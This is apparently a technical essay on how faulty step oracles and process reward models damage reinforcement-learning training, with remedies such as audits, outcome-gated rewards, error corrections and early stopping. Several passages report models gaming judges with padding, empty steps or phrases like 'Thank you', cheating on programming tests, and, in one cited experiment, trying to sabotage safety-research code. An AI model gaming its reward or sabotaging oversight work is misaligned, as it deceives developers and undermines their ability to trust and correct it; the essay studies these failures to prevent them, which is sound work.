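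Other tests have found a much less consistent link between distance from the base model and damage to other tasks. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.52 between KL divergence and the loss on other tasks, which corresponds to an $R^2$ of about 0.27. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found a moderate positive correlation on one dataset and often a negative one on another, though with only six results for each combination of model and task. That study compared ways of teaching a model new facts, so it is weaker evidence about reinforcement learning. Distance from the base model probably matters, but it doesn't determine the damage by itself.

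Reinforcement learning doesn't fully prevent forgetting either. In experiments on models that control robots, *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) found little forgetting only when training combined reinforcement learning with a large pretrained model and low-rank updates, which restrict how the weights can change. Removing any one of the three brought the forgetting back.

A faulty oracle may also weaken the model's tendency to stay close to its starting point. With accurate rewards, the updates die out once the model has mastered the task. Random wrong verdicts keep the updates going, so the model continues to change even when it has nothing left to learn.

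Yuan and colleagues trained without a KL penalty. Such a penalty should limit this drift, but the usual form might not have protected the mathematics scores. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that GRPO normally measures divergence only on inputs from the current task. With that penalty, the Tic-Tac-Toe model's replies to game boards would stay close to the base model's, but its replies to algebra problems could still change. The same paper proves that limiting divergence on the *old* task does bound the loss there.

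Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, gives a sense of how demanding such a guarantee is. If a test samples answers from the model and marks them right or wrong, then

$$\text{fall in success rate} \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}}$$

where KL is the divergence over whole answers to that test. To guarantee a fall of less than one percentage point, the divergence has to stay below 0.0002, which is tiny for an answer of several thousand words. Larger divergences may be harmless, but the inequality no longer rules out the loss.

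In experiments, the usual penalty has given weak protection. Cai and colleagues used one with a coefficient of 0.001, and their noisy model's score on ARC-Challenge still fell by 30 points. *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Visual Continual Learning with Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that removing the penalty made little difference in image-recognition tasks learned one after another.

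If drift explains the damage, the Tic-Tac-Toe model trained with 100 simulations should be further from the base model than those trained with 1,000 or 10,000, even though all three had 100 updates. If it isn't, drift can't explain why only that model got worse. A stronger test would be to train a control model with random rewards and stop it at the same distance from the base model as the 100-simulation model. If distance is what matters, the control should lose about as much on the other benchmarks.

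### Guessing and shorter reasoning

The Tic-Tac-Toe model reasons in text before each move. With a reliable search, careful reasoning earns more reward because it helps the model find the approved move. But if a weak search approves a different move each time it runs, the model can't predict the choice by reasoning, and a quick guess earns nearly as much reward. The model could learn to reason less, even on a competition problem that needs thousands of words of working.

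Random errors alone don't make guessing the better strategy. Under the noise that Cai and colleagues used, an answer with a chance $p$ of being right gets an average reward of $0.1 + 0.7p$, so improving $p$ always raises the reward, though by less than it would without noise. Guessing is better only if something else favours short answers, such as a length limit that cuts off long reasoning, or an oracle that systematically approves moves that look good at first glance, as a shallow search may well do.

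Some evidence suggests that models learn shortcuts of this kind. Gupta and Joshi describe a logic benchmark on which a model should find a general rule, but the checker tests only the labels the model assigns to the examples. Models trained with reinforcement learning often listed the labels one by one instead, and one model did so on up to 74% of the hard tasks. But the benchmark's checker accepts this shortcut, so the result doesn't show that a habit learned from a faulty checker lowers scores under a good one.

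The weak-oracle model lost the largest share of its starting score on the two AIME sets, where long reasoning matters most. This only weakly supports the idea that the model deliberates less, because almost any kind of damage affects long solutions most. If each of 30 steps becomes 1% less likely to succeed, the whole solution becomes about 26% less likely to succeed.

A direct test would compare how much the base model and the weak-oracle model write before answering. If the lengths match, shorter reasoning is not the cause. If the weak-oracle model writes less, the researchers could make it continue to the base model's usual length, and its scores should recover if shorter reasoning caused the damage.

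### Loss of diversity

Reinforcement learning can also narrow the range of answers a model gives. Suppose one model has a 40% chance of solving each problem in a set, while another always solves 40% of the problems and never solves the rest. With one attempt per problem, both score 40%. With eight attempts, the first model solves about 98% of the problems and the second still solves 40%. Zhu and Kang's model trained on wrong labels fits this pattern, since it fell below the base model only when it had several attempts.

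Yang and colleagues' comparison runs suggest that the effect can reach other subjects. Three methods that rewarded the model for confidence, without an answer key, lowered its average on other subjects from 27.7 to between 17.8 and 22.3, and its mathematics average fell too. In the runs with half the labels replaced by the model's own wrong answers, adding a penalty for overconfidence raised the average on other subjects by 7.1 points and mathematics by only 1.1. This supports diversity as a cause, but label smoothing, which is also meant to discourage overconfidence, lowered the average on other subjects by 6.7 points. These averages vary too much for either result to be decisive.

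If training only changes how success is spread across problems, accuracy with many attempts should fall but accuracy with one attempt should not. The weak-oracle model's single-attempt scores fell on all seven benchmarks, so this simple form of the mechanism can't be the whole explanation. It also can't fully explain the results for a Llama model that Cai and colleagues trained with a language model as judge. That model's average mathematics score fell from 12.6% to 8.7% with one attempt and from 23.2% to 16.4% with eight, roughly the same proportion.

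A less direct version is still possible. A model that considers fewer approaches within one long solution may get stuck more often, which would also lower its single-attempt score. If so, making the model start with several different approaches should recover much of the lost score.

### From wrong answers to wrong steps

Shared weights and drift affect other tasks in the same way whether a reward is for a final answer or a single step, because the approximation for task B depends only on the update. The noisy-answer studies therefore show that bad rewards can damage performance on other tasks, but their numbers don't apply to step rewards.

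One difference is which errors GRPO magnifies. On hard mathematics problems, most answers are wrong, so a false positive is rare and gets a large advantage. In a game where the oracle approves most moves, rejections are rare. If a search wrongly rejects one move out of 128 and approves the rest, that move gets an advantage of −11.3.

Tic-Tac-Toe and mathematics are also much less alike than the tasks Cai's and Yang's groups used. Those groups trained and tested on written questions, so a change in how the model finishes its answers could affect every test. A Tic-Tac-Toe move has its own format, so it is less clear how a formatting habit would spread to mathematics.

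Yuan and colleagues' Sudoku model did not decline generally despite its noisy step rewards, whereas noise badly damaged Llama in Cai and colleagues' experiments. The model may explain part of the difference, since Llama also tolerated less noise than Qwen in Lv and colleagues' experiments. Performance on other tasks can also fall without a faulty process oracle, as the Telecom result showed.

### When the model learns to cheat

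A separate worry is that a model that learns to exploit its rewards will also behave badly in other ways. In an experiment Anthropic reported in November 2025, a model learned ways to cheat on programming tests from documents, then trained in real coding environments where those cheats worked. Once it learned to cheat, it also misbehaved in unrelated evaluations, for example by trying to sabotage code for safety research. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting largely prevented the other misbehavior, though the model still cheated.

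This damage is different from a loss of skill. A model that sabotages code may still be able to write it correctly, so a mathematics benchmark could miss the problem. And a model that has become worse at algebra isn't necessarily more likely to deceive people.

The effect of the changed instruction also suggests that the wider misconduct depended on the model treating its behaviour as cheating. A Tic-Tac-Toe model that plays a losing corner because a weak search approved it is following its feedback, and nothing marks the move as forbidden. The risk applies more to a process oracle that the policy can knowingly fool, such as a judge that approves empty steps or a test that the policy can rewrite.

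Exploitation can also pass from one model to another through training data. Gupta and Joshi describe six models that first learned from another model's solutions, only 1.2% of which contained cheating. Two of them began to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their real performance collapsed. Of eight models trained without those solutions, two also learned to cheat, but their real performance levelled off rather than collapsing.

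## What limits the harm when the oracle cannot be made perfect?

The most direct remedy is a better oracle. More simulations per move turned a harmful Tic-Tac-Toe search into a useful one, and updating a PRM during training helps it stay accurate as the policy changes. When a better oracle isn't available or practical, developers have to limit the harm from its mistakes. How to do that depends on the kind of mistake, so they first need to know which kinds the oracle makes on the policy's own steps.

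### An audit of 200 steps

Suppose a developer draws 200 steps at random from the policy's latest attempts and gives them to a judge who is nearly always right, such as a complete Tic-Tac-Toe solver or a patient mathematician. The judge finds 120 good steps, of which the oracle had approved 96, and 80 bad ones, of which it had approved 24. The true-positive rate is 80% and the false-positive rate 30%, so *J* is 0.5. The 95% interval is

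$$J \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.8\times 0.2}{120}+\frac{0.3\times 0.7}{80}} = 0.5 \pm 0.12$$

or about 0.38 to 0.62. Halving its width would take 800 steps.

The formula assumes that the steps are independent. Gupta and Joshi report a correlation of 0.53 between a checker's failures within groups of eight attempts at the same question. If the 200 steps came from 25 such groups, they would provide only as much information as about 42 independent steps, and the interval would run from 0.23 to 0.77. It is better to take each step from a different problem.

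An overall *J* of 0.5 looks safe, but it can hide positions where the oracle prefers bad moves. Here are the same 200 steps, split by whether the position offered a tempting threat that loses, like the corner move in Tic-Tac-Toe:

| Type of position | Good steps approved | Bad steps approved | *J* | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tempting threat | 88 of 100 | 6 of 60 | 0.78 | 0.68 to 0.88 |
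| Tempting threat | 8 of 20 | 18 of 20 | −0.5 | −0.75 to −0.25 |
| All | 96 of 120 | 24 of 80 | 0.5 | 0.38 to 0.62 |

Forty steps are enough to show that the oracle teaches the wrong move in the second row. The developer should choose the categories before looking at the results, or check any surprising category on new steps, because a few out of dozens will look bad by chance.

One audit before training isn't enough, because the policy changes. Gupta and Joshi cite a judge without reference answers that caught 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a strong one. They also describe a run with a weak medical judge in which the share of newly credited criteria that didn't deserve credit grew from 39% to 65%. A small audit will also usually miss a rare trigger. If one step in a thousand contains a phrase that fools the oracle, a random sample of 200 steps has an 82% chance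 of missing it. The next audit will find the phrase once training has made it common. Developers can also test the oracle directly with empty steps, "Thank you" and other triggers that have worked before.

### Tying step rewards to the outcome

If the policy can exploit the oracle's errors, they won't stay at the rate the audit measured, so the reward for triggering them needs a limit. Minimum-form credit and potential-based shaping limit the reward from padding and loops. A reliable check of the final answer can also restrict the process reward model (PRM).

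Adding step rewards to the outcome reward doesn't work well. *Beyond Correctness* (Ye, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tried this with the average step score, and the combined reward produced lower scores than outcome-only training on all three models tested. For a small Llama model, the average fell from 23.6 to 15.7. The policies had learned to write long, repetitive solutions. The four methods below use the PRM for a narrower purpose.

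**Use the PRM only when every attempt fails.** Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026), in *VeriGate*, sample several attempts at a problem and check the answers. If some are right and some wrong, they use ordinary GRPO with the outcome reward. If all are right, they give no step rewards. If all are wrong, the outcome reward has nothing to teach, so they credit step $j$ of attempt $i$ with its PRM score and all the later ones, then normalise over every step in the group:

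$$c_{i,j}=\sum_{k\ge j} r_{i,k}, \qquad A_{i,j}=\frac{c_{i,j}-\bar c}{\sigma_c}$$

They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics with this rule and with simpler ones:

| Reward | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 71.11% | 39.80% |
| Product of the PRM's step scores | 31.16% | 14.20% |
| The same product, only when every attempt fails | 71.00% | 39.60% |
| Full VeriGate rule | 72.10% | 41.60% |

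The gate alone prevented the collapse, even with the crude product as the reward. With a 7B policy, the product caused no collapse. The policy scored 92.00% on GSM8K when trained with the product and 92.33% with outcome-only training.

Agrawal and colleagues report gains of about 20% and 12% over outcome-only training for the two sizes. These appear to be averages of relative improvements, and most of the 20% comes from one benchmark, where the score rose from 15.10% to 27.71%. In percentage points, the average gains are 3.0 and 1.6.

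The gate is also open more often than one would expect of a fallback. Before training, the 1.5B model failed every attempt on 45.6% of the MATH problems and 82.9% of a harder collection. The PRM would therefore supply most of the training signal on the harder collection, where Agrawal and colleagues found that its scores matched correctness worst. Summing the later scores also brings back some incentive to pad a failed attempt. They prove that a trick gives no advantage if it shifts or rescales every credit in a group equally. But the proof doesn't cover how exploitation starts, which is when one attempt uses a trick that the others don't.

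**Compare failures only with other failures.** Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, use the PRM on every problem. Their method, PROGRS, combines the step scores into one score $S_i$ per attempt and adds a bonus to the outcome advantage:

$$A_i = A_i^{\text{outcome}} + \lambda b_i,\qquad b_i=\begin{cases} S_i & \text{if the answer is right}\\ S_i-\bar S_{\text{wrong}} & \text{if it is wrong}\end{cases}$$

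Here $\bar S_{\text{wrong}}$ is the average score of the wrong attempts at that problem. In one of their examples, a fluent wrong solution scored 0.736 and the average for wrong attempts was 0.643, so the solution's bonus was 0.093 instead of 0.736.

Rezaei Ravari and colleagues argue that this subtraction leaves the average gradient unchanged, because the score function averages to zero. It does average to zero over all attempts, but not over the failed ones alone:

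$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}_{\text{wrong}}\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta\big]=\nabla_\theta P(\text{wrong})=-\nabla_\theta P(\text{right})$$

If we treat the average wrong score as a constant, subtracting it adds $\lambda \bar S_{\text{wrong}}\nabla_\theta P(\text{right})$ to the update. The subtraction therefore works like an extra reward for right answers. That reward is worth adding, but some of the benefit may then come from a stronger outcome reward. The comparison in PROGRS fits this reading. With four attempts per problem, subtracting the average of all the attempts, which leaves the average gradient nearly unchanged, gave 63.8% on MATH-500, while PROGRS gave 74.1%. A useful control would give every right answer a constant bonus and ignore the PRM.

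With a 1.5B policy and eight attempts per problem, PROGRS averaged 35.6 on six benchmarks, compared with 30.7 for DAPO, an outcome-only variant of GRPO. With a 7B policy, PROGRS averaged 42.1, slightly below the 42.6 of an outcome-only run. The efficiency comparison is based on the number of attempts and mostly leaves out the compute needed to run the PRM, even though the PRM was several times larger than the policy in the 1.5B experiment.

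**Use the PRM to choose what to train on.** Ye and colleagues call their method PROF, and it never turns a PRM score into a reward:

1. Sample more attempts than needed and check the final answers.
2. Average the step scores in each attempt, with a penalty for a single step or too many.
3. Keep a fixed number, with right and wrong answers as evenly balanced as possible. Among the right ones, keep those with the highest averages. Among the wrong ones, keep those with the lowest averages or choose at random.
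4. Train on the kept attempts with the outcome reward alone.

A wrong answer can't earn a reward this way, however highly the PRM scores it. Even with a much weaker PRM of 1.5 billion parameters, PROF's two variants averaged 51.0 and 50.5 on a 7B policy, above the 49.9 of outcome-only training, while the mixture of rewards reached 47.5.

The filter is only moderately accurate. Claude, used as a judge, found flawed reasoning in 26.28% of the correct answers in a sample from the untrained 7B model. Dropping the half of the correct answers with the lowest PRM averages removed 65.88% of the flawed ones, while dropping a random half would have removed about 50%. PROF also loses the main advantage of step feedback, because every step of a kept attempt gets the same credit and the policy learns nothing when all the attempts fail.

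**Protect the steps before the first error.** Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Save the Good Prefix*, use the PRM to find where a failed attempt first goes wrong. Their method, VPPO, gives each word the credit

$$A_t=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the final answer is right}\\ \alpha & \text{if it is wrong and the word is in the protected prefix}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

and subtracts the group's average. Take eight attempts, two of them right, with $\alpha = 0.5$ and a protected prefix covering a third of each failure. The average is 0.375, so words in right answers get +0.625, protected words +0.125 and the rest of each failed attempt −0.375. On the Sudoku with a wrong seventh digit, the rule would protect most of the first six fills and penalise the 4, but also the three correct fills after it.

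Mixing in at most 0.5 for a failure keeps it worth less than a success, however many of its steps are approved. When Liu and colleagues protected the whole prefix, the policy still exploited the reward by splitting its reasoning into many tiny steps, which moved more text in front of the first error. They reduced this by leaving the end of the prefix unrewarded, over a length equal to the question's. They chose the PRM's error threshold of 0.8 on ProcessBench, so it may be wrong for the policy's own steps. It would be better to set the threshold using an audit.

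VPPO added about a tenth to the running time of each update. Its gains, like those of the other methods, are small:

| Method | PRM's role when outcomes differ | PRM's role when every attempt fails | Average gain over outcome-only training, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriGate | None | Credits each step | +3.0 (1.5B), +1.6 (7B) |
| PROGRS | Adjusts each attempt's advantage | Ranks the failures | +4.9 (1.5B), −0.5 (7B) |
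| PROF, two variants | Selects attempts | None | +3.0 and +2.4 (1.5B), +0.7 and +1.8 (7B), +1.8 and −0.9 (Llama 3B) |
| VPPO | Protects good prefixes | Protects good prefixes | +1.7 and +1.9 (two 4B models), +1.4 (8B) |

The rows come from different benchmarks and training data, so they can't be used to rank the methods. But they suggest that tying a PRM to the outcome makes it mostly safe and modestly useful.

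All four methods need a final check that the policy can't exploit. The reported tests cover only mathematics, so they don't show whether the methods would have prevented the weak Tic-Tac-Toe search from damaging other skills. Reintroducing outcome feedback can also undo the protection that Farquhar and colleagues' one-step credit rule provides.

*GRPO-VPS* measures how much each part of the reasoning raises the model's own probability of the known correct answer, instead of using a separate judge. This removes the PRM's errors, but it needs an answer key, and a model can be confident for bad reasons.

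Developers can also repair a judge once they know which tricks fool it. Gupta and Joshi describe a judge of final answers that researchers fine-tuned on tricks found by a search. False positives fell from an average of 655 per training run to 42, and none of the eight collapses that occurred with the original judge recurred. But a new search found other tricks that fooled the repaired judges 8.75% to 31% of the time.

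### Correcting for known error rates

Random errors are the easiest to correct on paper. Cai and colleagues start from the average verdict, which is $\text{FPR} + J\,V^*$ when errors depend only on whether the step was good. Solving for $V^*$ gives their backward correction:

$$\hat r = \frac{\hat V-\text{FPR}}{J}$$

With the audit's overall rates, an approved step gets a reward of $(1-0.3)/0.5 = 1.4$ and a rejected step gets $-0.6$. The average reward is then $0.8\times1.4 - 0.2\times0.6 = 1$ for a good step and $0.3\times1.4 - 0.7\times0.6 = 0$ for a bad one, the same as with a perfect oracle.

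The correction restores the average but adds no information. The two rewards are now 2 apart instead of 1, so the noise doubles along with the signal. At *J* = 0.1 both would grow tenfold, and a small error in the estimated rates would matter a lot.

Cai and colleagues also propose a forward correction that needs only the false-negative rate (FNR). It multiplies the score function by

$$w=\begin{cases}\text{FNR} & \text{if the oracle approves}\\ \text{FNR}-1 & \text{if it rejects}\end{cases}$$

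For a good step, the average weight is $(1-\text{FNR})\,\text{FNR}+\text{FNR}\,(\text{FNR}-1)=0$. For a bad step, it is $\text{FPR}\cdot\text{FNR}+(1-\text{FPR})(\text{FNR}-1)=-J$. The average update therefore pushes away from bad steps with strength $J$. Because the score function averages to zero over all steps, the average update equals $J\,g^*$, a shorter version of the true gradient.

The uncorrected verdicts also give $J\,g^*$, so that result is less impressive than it looks. The two forward weights always differ by 1, as the raw rewards do, so the correction only subtracts a constant, which can change only the noise. If one wrong answer in a group of eight earns a reward by mistake, GRPO gives it an advantage of +2.65, while its forward weight is only +0.2 with an FNR of 20%. This is probably why the correction helps, and it fits the earlier finding that Cai and colleagues' corrected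 models kept their scores on other subjects.

GRPO's usual normalisation cancels both corrections. It subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, so any pair of rewards, such as 1.4 and −0.6, gives the same advantages as 1 and 0. Cai and colleagues therefore pass the corrected values directly to the update.

Sending a random share of rejected answers to a second verifier gives an estimate of the false-negative rate during training. Suppose a checker approves 500 answers and rejects 500. If the second verifier looks at 50 of the rejections and overturns 5, there are probably about 50 false negatives among the 500 rejections. That makes 550 correct answers, of which the checker rejected 50, or about 9%. The calculation assumes every approval is correct, so it can't detect false positives.

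Both corrections assume random errors, but the errors in the audit depend on the type of position. In positions with a tempting threat, correcting with the overall error rates gives a good step an average reward of $0.4\times1.4-0.6\times0.6=0.2$ and a bad one $0.9\times1.4-0.1\times0.6=1.2$. This increases the bad step's advantage from 0.5 to 1.0. Correcting each type of position with its own error rates would fix this, but only for types that the developer has thought to audit.

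Experiments with final answers show the same limits. Gupta and Joshi report that the forward correction raised a score from 20.4 to 31.2 when the checker wrongly rejected certain formats. With real verifiers, the gains over a rule-based reward were 1.2 to 2.8 points. On Zhu and Kang's wrong labels, which the model itself had produced, the forward correction failed even when it used the true error rates. Nobody had tested either correction against a false positive that the model could exploit.

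### Leaving out doubtful steps

An oracle that can tell when it is unsure could withhold its verdict, but giving the move a reward of 0 can have the same effect as rejecting it. Suppose an oracle approves four of eight moves (reward 1), rejects two (reward 0) and is unsure about two. If the unsure moves also get 0, the average reward is 0.5 and they fall 0.5 below it, just like the rejected moves. To withhold a verdict, the developer has to leave the unsure moves out of both the average and the update.

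We can partly measure how uncertain a tree search's feedback is. In the Tic-Tac-Toe position where random play favours the losing corner, the corner's average result is 0.07 higher than the edge's. With about 17 random games per move, each average has a standard error of about 0.23. The difference is too small to justify preferring either move, so a rule that required a clear difference would have withheld the reward.

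This protects against errors from too few samples but not against errors from a wrong method. A program that kept playing random games would eventually, with high confidence, wrongly rate the corner as better. PRMs can also give wrong scores with high confidence, as with the opening sentence that received the maximum reward in Tiwari and colleagues' experiment.

Nobody seems to have tested a step oracle that withholds verdicts in a setting like the Tsinghua games. The nearest evidence is indirect and comes from PROGRS, whose PRM estimates a low, middle and high value for each step's chance of success. Rezaei Ravari and colleagues use only the middle value. They do lower an attempt's score when its step scores fluctuate, and removing that penalty lowered the average across six benchmarks from 35.6 to 32.5. But steady scores can still be wrong, and the paper gives an example of a fluent but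 incorrect solution whose scores were very steady.

Dropping doubtful verdicts makes the feedback sparser. This may be worthwhile, since a few perfect verdicts were better than many noisy ones in the toy task. But doubtful steps are likely to be the hard ones, and a policy that gets feedback only on easy steps will stay weak where it most needs help. An audit should therefore report *J* on the steps that the oracle judges and the share of steps it leaves out, by type of position.

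### Holding the policy back, and stopping

Some errors will escape every audit. A KL penalty limits the damage without any knowledge of the error, but it limits learning too. In a single choice between a good and a bad action, where the starting policy picks the good one with probability $p_0$, training with a penalty of strength $\beta$ settles at

$$\frac{p}{1-p}=\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}\,e^{J/\beta}$$

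If $p_0$ is 70%, the two types of position in the audit end up here:

| Penalty strength $\beta$ | Good action chosen, *J* = 0.78 | Good action chosen, *J* = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 59% |
| 0.3 | 97% | 31% |
| 0.1 | over 99.9% | 1.5% |

The penalty that limits the loss to 11 points in the inverted positions also limits the gain to 14 points in the other positions. At the much smaller coefficients in common use, the penalty hardly changes where training ends up with rewards of 1 and 0, although a short run may stop long before that point. The penalty protects skills outside the game only if it also covers text from other tasks.

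The developer gives up less by stopping training early. This means regularly testing the policy on new problems with a reliable outcome check, saving a copy each time, and going back to the best copy when the score falls. With the oracle that reverses its verdicts in a tenth of states, the success rate rises a little before it drops, so this rule would leave a small gain instead of a large loss.

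The tests have to be frequent and large. Gupta and Joshi describe runs in which a policy began consistently fooling its judge within about 170 steps, so a test every 200 steps would come too late. At a success rate near 50%, reliably detecting a five-point fall between two tests takes about 1,600 fresh problems per test. Reusing the same problems reduces the noise, but choosing the best copy of the policy by its score on them inflates that score, so the final evaluation needs a separate set. The tests should also include other subjects, where the damage can be larger than on the trained task.

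A developer can combine these protections, and probably should. In their survey of 58 studies of unreliable checkers, Gupta and Joshi found no remedy shown to handle random, systematic and exploitable errors together. Only seven of the studies had tested defences against exploitable false positives during reinforcement learning, each on one task or a few models. VeriGate, PROGRS, PROF and VPPO all train on the final check, so even when they are combined, the policy may learn to fool that check too. Its score would then keep rising while the policy got worse, so the developer needs a measure that no part of the reward uses to decide when to stop training.
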